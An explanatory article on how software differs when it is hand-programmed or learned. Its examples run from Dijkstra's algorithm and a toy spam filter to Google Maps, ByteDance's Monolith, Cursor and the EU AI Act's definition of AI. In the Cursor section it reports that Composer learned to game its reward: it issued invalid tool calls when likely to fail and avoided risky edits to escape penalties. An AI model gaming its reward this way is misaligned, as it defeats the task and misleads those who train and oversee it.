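# Narrow machine learning, hand-designed search and general intelligence: when does software find its own solutions?

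## What is the difference between programming a solution and learning one?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs whose behaviour depends on data as well as on written instructions. In ordinary programming, a person works out how to solve a problem and writes the steps as code. In machine learning, the person writes code that adjusts numbers inside a model until the model does well on examples, and those numbers replace steps that a person would otherwise have to write. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used both methods since the 1950s, and many programs combine them. Either kind of program can return an answer that nobody typed in, so the two can look alike from the outside. Two very small programs, one written and one trained, show the difference.

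### A route finder

Five roads connect four towns, A, B, C and D. The road from A to B is 3 km long, A to C is 7 km, B to C is 3 km, B to D is 6 km and C to D is 2 km. The task is to find the shortest route from A to D.

On a map this small a person can list every route that visits no town twice: A–B–D and A–C–D are 9 km each, A–C–B–D is 16 km and A–B–C–D is 8 km. On a real map the list becomes hopelessly long. The standard remedy comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Dijkstra (1959), in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, settled the towns one at a time, in order of their distance from the start. A settled town has a final distance. An unsettled town has at most a provisional one, the length of the best route to it so far. Each round has two steps:

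1. Follow every road from the town settled last to its unsettled neighbours. If this gives a shorter way to a neighbour, replace that neighbour's provisional distance.
2. Settle the unsettled town with the smallest provisional distance.

| Town settled last | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 km | 3 | 7 | none yet |
| B, at 3 km | final | 6 | 9 |
| C, at 6 km | final | final | 8 |
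| D, at 8 km | final | final | final |

Two entries get shorter along the way. The direct road to C is 7 km, but the detour through B is 3 + 3 = 6 km. The first route to D, through B, is 9 km, but the route through B and C is 6 + 2 = 8 km. A settled distance can never get shorter. Any other route to the nearest unsettled town would first have to pass through a town at least as far away, and the rest of the route couldn't reduce the total because no road has a negative length.

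Dijkstra's procedure searches in all directions. Suppose A also has a road to a village E, 2 km away in the opposite direction from D. The procedure settles E before any other place because E is nearest. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, ranked each place by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go. For roads, they suggested using the straight-line distance to the destination as the estimate. If E is 9 km from D in a straight line, its total is 2 + 9 = 11 km. The best route is only 8 km, so the search never explores the roads beyond E.

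Straight-line distance is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a choice without guaranteeing the best one. It may favour a road that ends at a river. Yet Hart and colleagues proved that the search as a whole still finds the shortest route, provided the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly warned in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his survey of the young field, against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof".

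Both route finders use hand-designed search, a procedure written by people that tries possibilities in a fixed way and keeps the best. People supplied the map, the measure of success, the order of the steps and the heuristic, but the program found the route A–B–C–D. If the road between C and D is closed, the same code finds a different route, 9 km long. The procedure doesn't change with use, so after a million journeys the program handles the next one exactly as it handled the first. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction* gives a similar example of an online shop, whose software follows the same business logic, however many orders it processes, until its developers decide to update it.

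### A spam filter

The second program estimates the probability that an email is spam. It uses a single clue, or feature: whether the message contains the word "prize". Let x be 1 if the word is there and 0 if it is not, and let w be a number, the weight, that sets how much the word counts. The estimate is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)),

a formula that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, so p = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 for every message, which is no better than a coin toss.

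Now a user marks a message containing "prize" as spam. Write y = 1 for a spam label and y = 0 for a wanted message. The program then changes its weight by a fixed rule:

new w = old w + learning rate × (y − p) × x.

With a learning rate of 1, the new weight is 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and p is about 0.62 for the next message containing "prize". If that message is also spam, the weight rises to 0.88 and p to 0.71. If the user then marks a school newsletter with the date of prize day as wanted, the weight falls to 0.17 and p to 0.54. A learning rate of 1 causes large swings like this, so developers normally use a much smaller value.

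The weight in this example is a parameter, a number in the model that is set by training rather than written by a programmer. This model has one parameter, while a large neural network, which is made of many layers of such weighted sums, has billions. Training automatically adjusts the parameters so that the model scores better on an objective, the measure of success that people give the system to optimise. Here the objective is a penalty of −ln p for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for a wanted one, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The update rule is derived from the penalty using calculus, and it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. The first update cut the penalty on the first message from 0.69 to 0.47.

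People supplied the feature, the formula, the objective, the update rule and the learning rate, and users supplied the labels, but training set the weight. If nine in ten messages with "prize" in them are spam, training with a small learning rate brings the weight close to 2.2, the value at which p is 0.9. The weight reflects a pattern in one person's mail that the programmer may never have known about.

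Training also uses a hand-designed search. People wrote the update rule, which looks for a good weight much as the route finder looks for a good route. Minsky described this sort of search as hill-climbing, in which the program tries small changes to each number, takes a step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. He valued it because the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. He also saw that the climb can end on a minor peak or, worse in his view, on a flat stretch where small changes don't affect the score and so don't show which direction to take. The spam filter differs from the route finder in that the weight it finds stays in the program and shapes every later answer, while a route answers one question and can then be discarded.

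The developers may stop the updates and release the filter with whatever weight it has reached. The filter is then a frozen model, which means its parameters no longer change while people use it. It no longer learns, but its behaviour still comes from training.

The example also shows how much people's choices limit what training can find. When a message lacks the word "prize", x is 0, so p is 0.5 whatever the weight, and the update rule changes nothing. This filter therefore can't learn that "lottery" is suspicious, however much mail it trains on. Larger neural networks are less limited in this way because their inner layers can form their own features from raw text or pixels.

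### Performance on unseen cases

A perfect score on old mail is little evidence that a program will label new mail correctly. The program could get that score by storing every marked message with its label and looking each one up, which would be no use on the next message. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates this with two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. One memorises all the answers. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets 90% right. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser does better. If every question is new, she may freeze, while her classmate can still expect about 90%. Generalisation is the ability to do well on cases that were not in the training data, and nearly all of a learned model's practical value depends on it.

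The textbook separates two quantities. The training error is the average penalty over the n examples used in training:

training error = (1/n) × (penalty on example 1 + … + penalty on example n).

The generalisation error is the average penalty the model would incur on an endless stream of new examples from the same source. Developers can't calculate this exactly, so they estimate it on examples they kept out of training. If the error on those examples is much higher than the training error, the model has overfitted, meaning it has matched chance features of its training data. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass exactly through any set of points, even points placed at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern. The same is true of deep neural networks because they are so flexible, and developers need held-out data to tell whether a network has found anything general.

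Even that evidence is reliable only under certain conditions. If developers repeatedly use the same test examples to choose between models, their choices slowly adapt to those examples. The calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so once spammers start writing "pr1ze", the filter's past accuracy is no longer a good guide to its performance.

### Where the feedback comes from

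In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. The spam filter's supervisors are its users, who mark emails as spam. Models can also learn this way to diagnose diseases from scans or estimate a house's price from its size and location, as long as somebody has collected cases with known outcomes. The method is direct, but it requires a lot of labelling, and the model depends on the labellers' judgment. If users mark newsletters as spam because they are bored with them, the filter will learn that newsletters are spam.

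Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data itself. A program hides a word in a sentence, the model estimates which word is missing, and the hidden word serves as the label. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, get most of their initial training this way. The arithmetic is similar to the spam filter's, but it produces a probability for each possible next word instead of a single probability of spam. People still choose the texts and decide what to hide, but no one has to read and label the texts, so the training data can include a large share of everything on the internet.

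Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the right answers. The program acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The reward may come late. In a game, for example, the program may receive it only after losing, and must then work out which of its forty moves caused the loss. People have to define the reward, but they don't need to know which actions earn it, so training can produce a way of playing that no person has demonstrated.

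### Mitchell's definition and Samuel's program

By the usual textbook definition, given in Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with experience. For the spam filter, the task is sorting mail, the measure is the share of messages sorted correctly, and the experience is the stream of labelled messages. The route finder doesn't learn by this definition, because its answers never improve.

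The definition is so broad that knowing only that a product "learns" tells us little about it. Riddle (1999), in notes for a machine-learning course, pointed out that it includes programs that merely store earlier results, and even a database that answers questions better after its users have updated it. If the route finder stored past journeys, it would count as learning when measured by speed but not by the length of its routes. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) arranged systems along a spectrum according to what experience changes inside them: databases change stored statements, adaptive control systems change parameters, and systems that form concepts change structures.

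Many introductions say that machine learning gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". O'Reilly's *The Machine Learning Landscape* credits the phrase to Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who taught a computer to play draughts (checkers). Samuel was more guarded in his own account of that work, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He hoped that learning from experience would remove the need for much of the detailed programming effort, but his own program still required a lot of it.

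Samuel's program looked several moves ahead, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine (a method called minimax), and then scored the positions it reached. It could not search to the end of every game, which would involve some 10^40 choices of move by Minsky's figure, so its choice of move depended on these scores. Each score was a weighted sum of terms that measured properties of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel wrote 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. The program itself set the weights, including whether each term counted for or against a position.

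Samuel's program adjusted its weights by comparing the score it had given a position on its previous move with a score obtained by looking ahead from the present position. The second score was more reliable because it drew on later stages of the game. If it was higher, the earlier score had been too pessimistic, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had favoured the position. It moved a term to the back of the reserve list if that term repeatedly proved the least informative. Samuel ran two copies of the player against each other. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta kept its weights fixed and adopted Alpha's when Alpha won. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to escape the minor peaks where hill-climbing can get stuck.

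Samuel fixed the weight on having more pieces than the opponent, so the draughts program could not change it through learning. He called this term in effect part of the machine's instructions, because it defined the task. With its sign reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and practice would make it better at losing them. The penalty defines the spam filter's task in the same way.

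The learning worked, within limits. Over a first series of 28 games, the program improved from extremely poor play to what observers called better than average, and Samuel reported that a program could learn to outplay its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. It later beat a strong human player, Robert Nealey, in a single game. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, many people then wrongly concluded that computers had solved draughts, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that the much improved program still could not outplay the masters. He had also wanted the program to invent its own terms, but in 1959 he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

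### Learned, new and general

People who say that a program "found its own solution" may mean that it learned its behaviour, that the solution is new, or that the program has general intelligence, which is the ability to do or learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true without the others.

Samuel's work shows that a program can learn something people already know. Besides the player that adjusted weights, he built one that learned by rote, storing positions with their scores until it held about 53,000 of them. Samuel found that it soon imitated the opening play of masters. The program had learned these openings, since nobody had programmed them in, but any good player could have found them in a book.

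The route finder, by contrast, can find a new solution without learning anything. Given the map of a district that opened last week, it may return a route that nobody has worked out before. The novelty is slight, because the method it uses was published in 1959. A new method would be a bigger advance, and there is now one for the same family of problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a faster way to find the shortest distances between all pairs of points in a network. Computer scientists had conjectured that the work must grow essentially as the cube of the number of points. The new method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995, which refutes the conjecture but is of no practical use to drivers. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, the proof was produced by a learned system, an internal model at the AI company Anthropic,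 and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

Whether a system is learned also doesn't determine how wide a range of tasks it can perform. Samuel's draughts player was a narrow system, one that performs a single task or a small family of tasks, and he said his approach required reprogramming for each new application. He contrasted it with networks that start from random connections and learn by reward and punishment, which he thought might one day lead to general-purpose learning machines but were a long way from practical use. Written programs are often narrow too, but some apply to many kinds of problem. Hart and colleagues listed telephone routing, mazes, circuit board layout and theorem proving among the problems that can be represented as a search for the lowest-cost path. Much of that breadth comes from people, who must first turn each problem into points, connections and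 costs, and find a suitable estimate of the remaining distance.

Novelty and generality are also separate properties. Samuel's weight-adjusting player never learned conventional openings. It played its own, which were usually weak, and it could do nothing except play draughts. A language model that explains a recipe, a tenancy agreement and long division has far greater range, even if every explanation it gives is already in a textbook.

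## Which parts of everyday software are learned, and do they keep learning?

In a navigation app, people wrote the procedure that searches for a route, and training set the parameters of the model that predicts how long the route will take. Google's engineers have described both parts of Google Maps in some detail.

### Inside a navigation app

The search is a faster descendant of Dijkstra's procedure. Sinop and Ahmed (2021) explained in *Efficient Partitioning of Road Networks* that the original explores so many roads that even a route within one metropolitan area takes seconds to compute. Google therefore cuts the map into pieces with few roads between them. Staten Island in New York is one such piece. In the engineers' example, a driver enters by the Goethals or the Outerbridge crossing and leaves by the Verrazzano bridge, so the app can add shortcuts between those points and ignore the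 island's side streets.

The program finds the pieces without any training. It takes random walks through the street network. A walk that starts on the island usually stays there because few roads lead off it, so places that the same walks keep visiting belong together. The program then looks for places to divide the network that cut through few roads, and it repeats this until the pieces reach a size the engineers chose by experiment.

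The learned part produces the estimated time of arrival, or ETA. According to a flow chart from DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, the routing system supplies routes, a neural network predicts their travel times, and the app then ranks the routes by ETA. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the network. The engineers divided roads into segments, mostly 50 to 100 metres long, and joined about 20 at a time into stretches that follow common routes. For each stretch, the network receives current speeds, the usual speeds for that hour over the past 17 weeks, and the length and class of each road. It combines this information across connected segments, so a jam on one segment can affect the prediction for its neighbours. The engineers trained the network to match the times that real vehicles took.

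Traffic changes during a trip, so Google trained separate models for traffic now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Suppose the first stretch takes 12 minutes. For the next stretch, the app looks up the predicted travel times for 10 and 20 minutes ahead, say 5 and 7 minutes. Ordinary written code then takes the value a fifth of the way between them, 5.4 minutes.

In cities such as Sydney, the network reduced the number of badly wrong arrival times by more than 40%. It replaced another learned system, a linear regression for each road segment, so this figure doesn't compare learning with hand-written rules. A live test in January 2021 comes closer to that comparison. In New York, the typical error for a trip (the root mean square) was 155 seconds when the program added up the usual travel times for the hour, 130 seconds when it used current travel times, and 119 seconds with the network.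 A simpler trained network that ignored how the segments connect had an error of 120 seconds. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on past trips, and only about a second from including the connections. The comparison slightly favours both networks because they had backup models for roads with missing data.

Running the network for every request would take too much computation, so Google's servers keep its predictions in a table and refresh them. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tested a refresh every 15 seconds and found no measurable loss with intervals of up to two minutes. New inputs can thus change the predictions all day while the parameters stay the same, which can easily look like learning from the outside. Google's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* reports more than 5 million traffic updates a second, but these are new facts about roads and don't show that any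 model is learning from them.

Drivers also care about more than speed. Google's engineers used to account for this with hand-set penalties. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) compared those penalties with preferences learned from trips. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain the choices people made. They measured how often the suggested route exactly matched the one people drove. Worldwide, routes chosen by travel time alone matched 38.9% of car trips. Hand-set penalties raised this to 42.8%, and learned rewards to 49.6%.

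*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham, England, that Google's system had marked as private property because of a large gate. The system sent drivers on a detour, but the gate was almost never closed and drivers kept using the road. Training gave the road a high reward, so the app now recommends it, although nobody wrote a rule about the gate.

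Even so, Google kept the hand-written search algorithm. A reward model with 360 million parameters scores every road in advance, and Google stores the scores in a database. When a request arrives, the fast search algorithm uses them to find the best path. A model that chose each turn itself would have to run at every step of every request, which Barnes and colleagues considered impractical for many online services.

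Newer systems still divide the work this way. *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* (Ahmadian, 2025) describes ETA models for carpool lanes. Nobody had labelled past trips by lane, so a program first sorted them by speed and distance from the centre of the road. Google then trained the models on the sorted trips. ETA accuracy improved by 75% for drivers who use the feature.

Alibaba's Chinese app Amap uses learning more heavily. *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, now in full use, that calculates new scores for roads for each request, partly from the user's past routes. A version of Dijkstra's algorithm that searches from both ends then finds the route with the lowest total score. For an alternative route, the model recalculates the scores with the first route as an extra input, and the search runs again.

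The hand-written search also affects how Amap's model learns. Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't work with negative edge weights, so the engineers added a step that prevents the network from producing any. They also can't use calculus to trace how a small change in a parameter alters the route the search returns, so training uses a ready-made set of routes and adjusts the edge weights so that the route closest to the driver's actual one has the lowest total weight.

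### Seven other products

Many other products mix written and learned parts, in very different proportions. The table shows typical arrangements, and individual products may differ.

| Product | What people design | What training sets | When learning happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Block lists, checks on the sender, the score that sends a message to the spam folder | The estimate that a message is spam | In regular retraining on users' reports; some filters also adjust to each user |
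| Phone keyboards | Layout, dictionary, rules for replacing a word | Predictions of the intended key and the next word | Mostly before release; the phone also stores words its owner adds |
| Recommendation feeds | Bans on certain content, rules for variety, the value of a like or a minute watched | The chance that a user will click, watch or buy | From every few days to every minute |
| Photo recognition | Albums, search, the similarity needed to group two faces | A network that turns an image into numbers or labels | Before release; naming a face normally only stores a label |
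| Fraud detection | Spending limits, blocked accounts, the score that stops a payment | The estimate that a payment is fraudulent | In regular retraining, after customers and banks confirm which payments were fraudulent |
| Video-game opponents | Route finding, scripted behaviour, difficulty settings | Usually nothing | Usually never; before release in the few games with trained opponents |
| Chat assistants | Standing instructions, tools, filters, the memory feature | The language model | Before release, with new versions every few months |

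A computer opponent that corners the player is usually using a route finder and a list of conditions, though players have long called such opponents "AI". Designers have reason to prefer this approach because they can predict what the opponent will do and adjust how hard it is to beat. Sophy, a racing opponent in *Gran Turismo 7*, is an exception because it was trained. Unlike most game opponents, chat assistants get nearly all their ability from training.

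A product can change its behaviour without any learning. If a bank lowers the score at which it stops a payment, it will refuse more payments that same day, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. AI systems have discovered some of the routines in ordinary software, so written code doesn't always come from a person.

### Four meanings of "self-learning"

Companies use the term "self-learning" for at least four processes, only two of which change a model's parameters.

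In periodic retraining, developers gather new data, train a new version, test it and replace the old one. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this process for the code completion model in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. GitHub trained the model in several stages, teaching it recent programming syntax and then how to fill a gap in existing code. The model does not keep learning between releases.

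Continuous updating shortens the cycle to hours or minutes and uses data from people using the product at the time. This is learning in use, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a product "learns from you".

A chat assistant can also adapt within one conversation. If a user mentions that "the twins" are two cats, later answers will reflect this because the software feeds the earlier messages back into the model with each new one. In terms of the spam filter, this changes the input x but not the weight w. The effect normally ends with the conversation. It can also be weak, and some models fail to improve even when they play the same game repeatedly.

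The last process is storing notes or user data. An assistant with a memory feature saves a line such as "the user has two cats" and adds it to the input of later conversations. A keyboard that stops correcting an unusual surname may simply have added it to a list. A user can remove the effect of such an entry by deleting it. Information in the parameters is much harder to remove because training spreads it over many numbers.

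All four processes can improve performance with experience, so all can count as learning under Mitchell's definition. They differ in how widely they apply. A correction in a chat helps in that chat, a stored note helps one user, and a change to shared parameters can alter the product for everyone. An assistant may also use the same message in several of these processes, by responding to it immediately, saving a note of it, and passing it to the company for training a later model.

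### Monolith: learning from clicks within minutes

ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, built a recommendation system called Monolith that learns while people use it. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described two kinds of parameters in its models. Each user and each item, such as a video or an advert, has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. A neural network that all users share combines these lists into a prediction, such as the chance of a click. Learning then works as follows:

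1. When the app shows an item, it records the information that the model used.
2. The user's response arrives separately. A program matches it with the record to make a labelled example. Somebody may buy a product days after seeing it, so the program keeps unmatched records on disk.
3. Training machines use the example to adjust their copy of the parameters.
4. At intervals of minutes, the system copies the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. It copies the parameters of the shared network only once a day, when traffic is low.

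The two schedules greatly reduce copying. The models usually take up several terabytes, but if 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, the update is only about 400 megabytes. The shared network changes more slowly, and the engineers saw no noticeable loss from using an older copy. They also wrote rules that make the system ignore users and items that appear too rarely to learn from, and delete those inactive for a set time.

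Liu and colleagues measured the benefit on a public set of advertising data covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days and compared versions with and without further updates on the last two. Their score, known as AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without updates, the score was about 79.4%. Updates every five hours raised it to 79.66%, and hourly updates raised it to 79.78%. Half-hourly updates added only another 0.02 points, for a score of 79.80%.

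The gain was far larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't give the underlying scores or explain why the gain was larger. Part of the reason may be that new adverts and users constantly appear on a live service, and a model trained in batches has no useful embeddings for them until its next training run.

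### Cursor: learning from accepted suggestions

The code editor Cursor used a continuously updated language model for its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

A wrong suggestion is a distraction, so it is often better to show nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot used a separate small model to decide. It had a formula of the same type as the spam filter's, with 11 inputs, and written code hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train the main model to hold back poor suggestions. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers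 accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. People set this threshold when they choose the rewards, but they don't write a formula for p. Jain presumes that the model comes to represent p somewhere in its parameters.

The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each version to users and collect their responses before it could compute the next. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 out of every 100 suggestions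 would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released new versions as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, though each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions.

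Live training also taught Composer ways to score well without doing the intended task. Composer issues commands, known as tool calls, to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer wasn't penalized for issuing one on a difficult task. The model learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. They caught the second through monitoring and changed the reward.

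### Why most models stay frozen

ByteDance and Cursor get quick, plentiful feedback, and a single bad suggestion does little harm. Many products lack one or both of these advantages. Jain noted that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months.

One reason to keep a model frozen between releases is that test results apply to the parameters tested, and an update changes them. Even versions saved at different points in a single training run can differ a good deal. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues called this variability the main obstacle to releasing their travel-time network, because users would get different results from different versions. They reduced it by adjusting the learning rate automatically and using a running average of the parameters. A company that updates its model every few hours must test it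 just as often, which leaves little time for people to examine the results. Cursor runs automatic tests on each new version of Composer and releases it only if they show no significant decline.

Users can manipulate a model that learns from them. For example, a spam filter's weight for the word "prize" might settle at 2.2, which corresponds to an estimated 90% chance of spam. With a learning rate of 0.01, a spammer with enough accounts could lower that estimate to 50% by marking about 310 of their own "prize" messages as wanted, provided no honest labels arrived in the meantime. Sellers can try something similar with a recommendation feed by clicking on their own products. Freezing the model prevents this kind of attack, although people can still look for messages that it misclassifies.

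Updates can also damage old skills, because the same parameters contribute to many predictions and training on new cases may change them in ways that make predictions for old cases worse. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It is a practical problem for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that predicts travel times. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DSETA*, attributed about 60% of DiDi's major prediction failures in 2024 to irregular congestion. A model that never updates handles such congestion badly, but one that adjusts too much to a single blocked motorway may then mispredict normal traffic.

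DiDi's system therefore updates on two schedules. Every hour it trains on the latest trips, with key parts of the model frozen so that a temporary jam can't overwrite them. Once a day it trains on data from several recent days, and its objective has two terms:

error on actual travel times + λ × difference from the previous day's model.

The second term penalises the new model for predicting differently from the old one, and the engineers set the size of that penalty with λ. Daily training also revisits weekly patterns so that the model retains them. In live tests this reduced the average error by 6.62% in Beijing, 2.40% in Xi'an and 0.73% in Wuhan. DiDi now uses the system for hundreds of millions of requests a day, though the gain in Wuhan was very small for such an elaborate system.

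### Medical software that changes after approval

A mistaken update matters much more in a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a specific version of a device, and the manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change. This process suits fixed products better than learned ones, which may need repeated adjustment, according to the National Law Review. For instance, a program that reads scans may become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners, and a full application for every retrained version would delay the fix.

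The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the agency reviews them together with the device. Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

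The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and another final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considered the new title the most noteworthy difference between the December text and the earlier draft, because it covers AI in general rather than only machine learning. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

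The maker of a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it once a year on images from new scanners. The plan would specify which images the maker would collect, how accurate the new version must be on scans kept out of training, and what happens if it falls short. Looking for tumours as well would be a new purpose and would need its own application.

Cursor also tests each version before release, but it alone chooses the tests and the pass mark. With a change plan, the regulator examines both before the first update. Change plans best suit periodic retraining, because a model that changed its parameters after every patient would leave little opportunity to validate one version before the next replaced it.

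### Questions an outsider can ask

Buyers, journalists and regulators rarely see a product's code, but they can ask the company about it:

1. **What does the trained model produce, and what does written code do with it?** "The model predicts travel times and a search ranks the routes" is an informative answer. "Our AI optimises your journey" is not.
2. **What data did the company train it on, and what counted as success?** A feed trained to increase clicks will recommend different things from one trained to increase purchases, even if both use the same kind of network.
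3. **When did the parameters last change, and what will cause the next change?** A version number with a release date suggests periodic retraining. "Constantly updated" may mean only that the product receives fresh traffic reports or prices.
4. **What does the product store about each user?** People can partly check this for themselves by clearing their history or switching off the memory feature. If the personal touches vanish at once, they probably came from stored data.
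5. **What did the company compare the product with?** A large improvement over an older model doesn't show how well a simple written rule would do. Google's trial in New York was informative because it included plain sums of travel times.
6. **Who tests an update, and can the company undo it?** A company that updates a model several times a day should be able to name the automatic tests that stop a bad version and say how quickly it can restore the previous one.

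## Where does the law draw the line between AI and ordinary software?

In the European Union, companies need to know whether a product is an "AI system" because most of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies only to products that are. The Act's definition took effect on 2 February 2025 and closely follows the wording of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Four days later, the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) announced guidance on how to interpret it. In April the Commission, the EU's executive body, had approved the text but not yet formally adopted it, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The adopted version, the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025 and numbered C(2025) 5053.

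### Inference is required, learning in use is not

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and works towards explicit or implicit objectives. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text, suggestions or decisions, that can affect the physical world or a digital one. It also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

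Most of these conditions exclude very little software. All software runs on machines, and the European Commission accepts a program as autonomous enough if it produces output by itself from input that a person typed in, as a route finder does. The most important condition is inference, which the Commission calls "key" and "indispensable".

"Infer" covers producing an answer from an input, but the Commission applies the word mainly to the building phase, in which a system derives a model or an algorithm from data or from encoded knowledge. For the spam filter that counts the word "prize", that phase was the training that turned users' labels into a weight. The filter doesn't have to keep inferring in this sense after release, because the Commission, citing an OECD memorandum, separates building from use and doesn't require every element of the definition in both phases.

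"Adaptiveness" means self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while people use it. The word "may" in the definition makes it optional, so a frozen model, which doesn't learn after release, still counts as AI. Whether a product learns after release can matter under other rules, such as those on updating medical devices.

Under EU law, software can count as AI without being trained. Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the AI Act, names two kinds of AI technique, machine learning and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's examples of the second include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using doctors' knowledge written down as rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, likewise has a separate data-quality rule for high-risk AI systems built without training a model,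 and it covers only the data used for testing.

### The four exclusions

Recital 12 also excludes simpler traditional software and systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition.

| Excluded group | The Commission's examples | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | A model that approximates cloud physics within a weather forecast; a model that predicts demand so that a satellite network can allocate bandwidth | They make an established calculation faster or more efficient |
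| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers; an ordinary spreadsheet; a dashboard of sales figures | They follow fixed instructions, or only describe data |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic score for each position | They apply predefined rules and need no learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, or a share price from its historical average | A basic statistical rule achieves the same performance |

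Of the four groups, basic data processing is the easiest to recognise. A sales dashboard, for example, shows which products sold well but doesn't recommend which ones to promote. The other three groups are harder to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines.

### Does the line hold?

In paragraph 33 the European Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system. In paragraph 42 it excludes established methods such as linear and logistic regression. Yet the "prize" filter is a logistic regression, because it turns a weighted input into a probability and fits the weight to labelled examples. The Commission adds that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Email providers have used trained spam filters for more than twenty years, so this test also suggests excluding them, contrary to paragraph 33.

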